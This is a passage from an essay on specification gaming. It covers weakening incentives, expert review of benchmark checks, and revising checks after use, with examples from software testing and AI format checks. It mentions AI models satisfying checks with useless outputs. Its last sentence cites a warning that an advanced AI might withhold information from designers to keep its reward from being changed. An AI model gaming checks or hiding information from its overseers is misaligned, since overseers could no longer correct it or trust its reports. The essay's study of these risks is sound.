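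Weakening the incentive can remove most of the harm. In the earlier example, a programmer who gave tests twice as much weight as maintainability produced software worth 1.34, compared with 1.41 for an even split. Suppose she cared equally about both until her employer offered a bonus for passing tests. If the bonus were a quarter as large, she would spend 61 per cent of the day on tests instead of 80, and the software would still be worth 1.41 to two decimal places. Her employer would gain if the smaller bonus also made her work longer.

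For AI models, though, a weaker incentive may also remove most of the benefit. In Yoon and colleagues' experiments with format checks, a penalty strong enough to restore the quality of the answers left almost no improvement in following the constraints.

Developers can also have people review the specification. Amrollahi and colleagues recommend that experts do this while building a benchmark, because the review then serves every model tested on it. A reviewer can look for the least useful output that would still pass, such as a derangement function that rejects everything. Concrete cases also help, because a manager may find it easier to say whether a service with no methods should comply than to compare two formulas.

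Finally, developers can plan to revise the check after people have used the results. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that people sometimes deliberately leave a contract incomplete because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. CompCert's main developer similarly extended the proofs to more of the compiler, partly in response to bugs that random testing had found.

Revision is less suitable when early mistakes are serious or hard to notice. The billing company can refund an overcharge and correct its rule, but the clinic can't undo the harm if a wrong letter leads a patient to keep taking a blood thinner before an operation. A doctor should therefore read the letter before the clinic sends it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also warn that a more advanced AI system might withhold information from its designers to stop them changing its reward.
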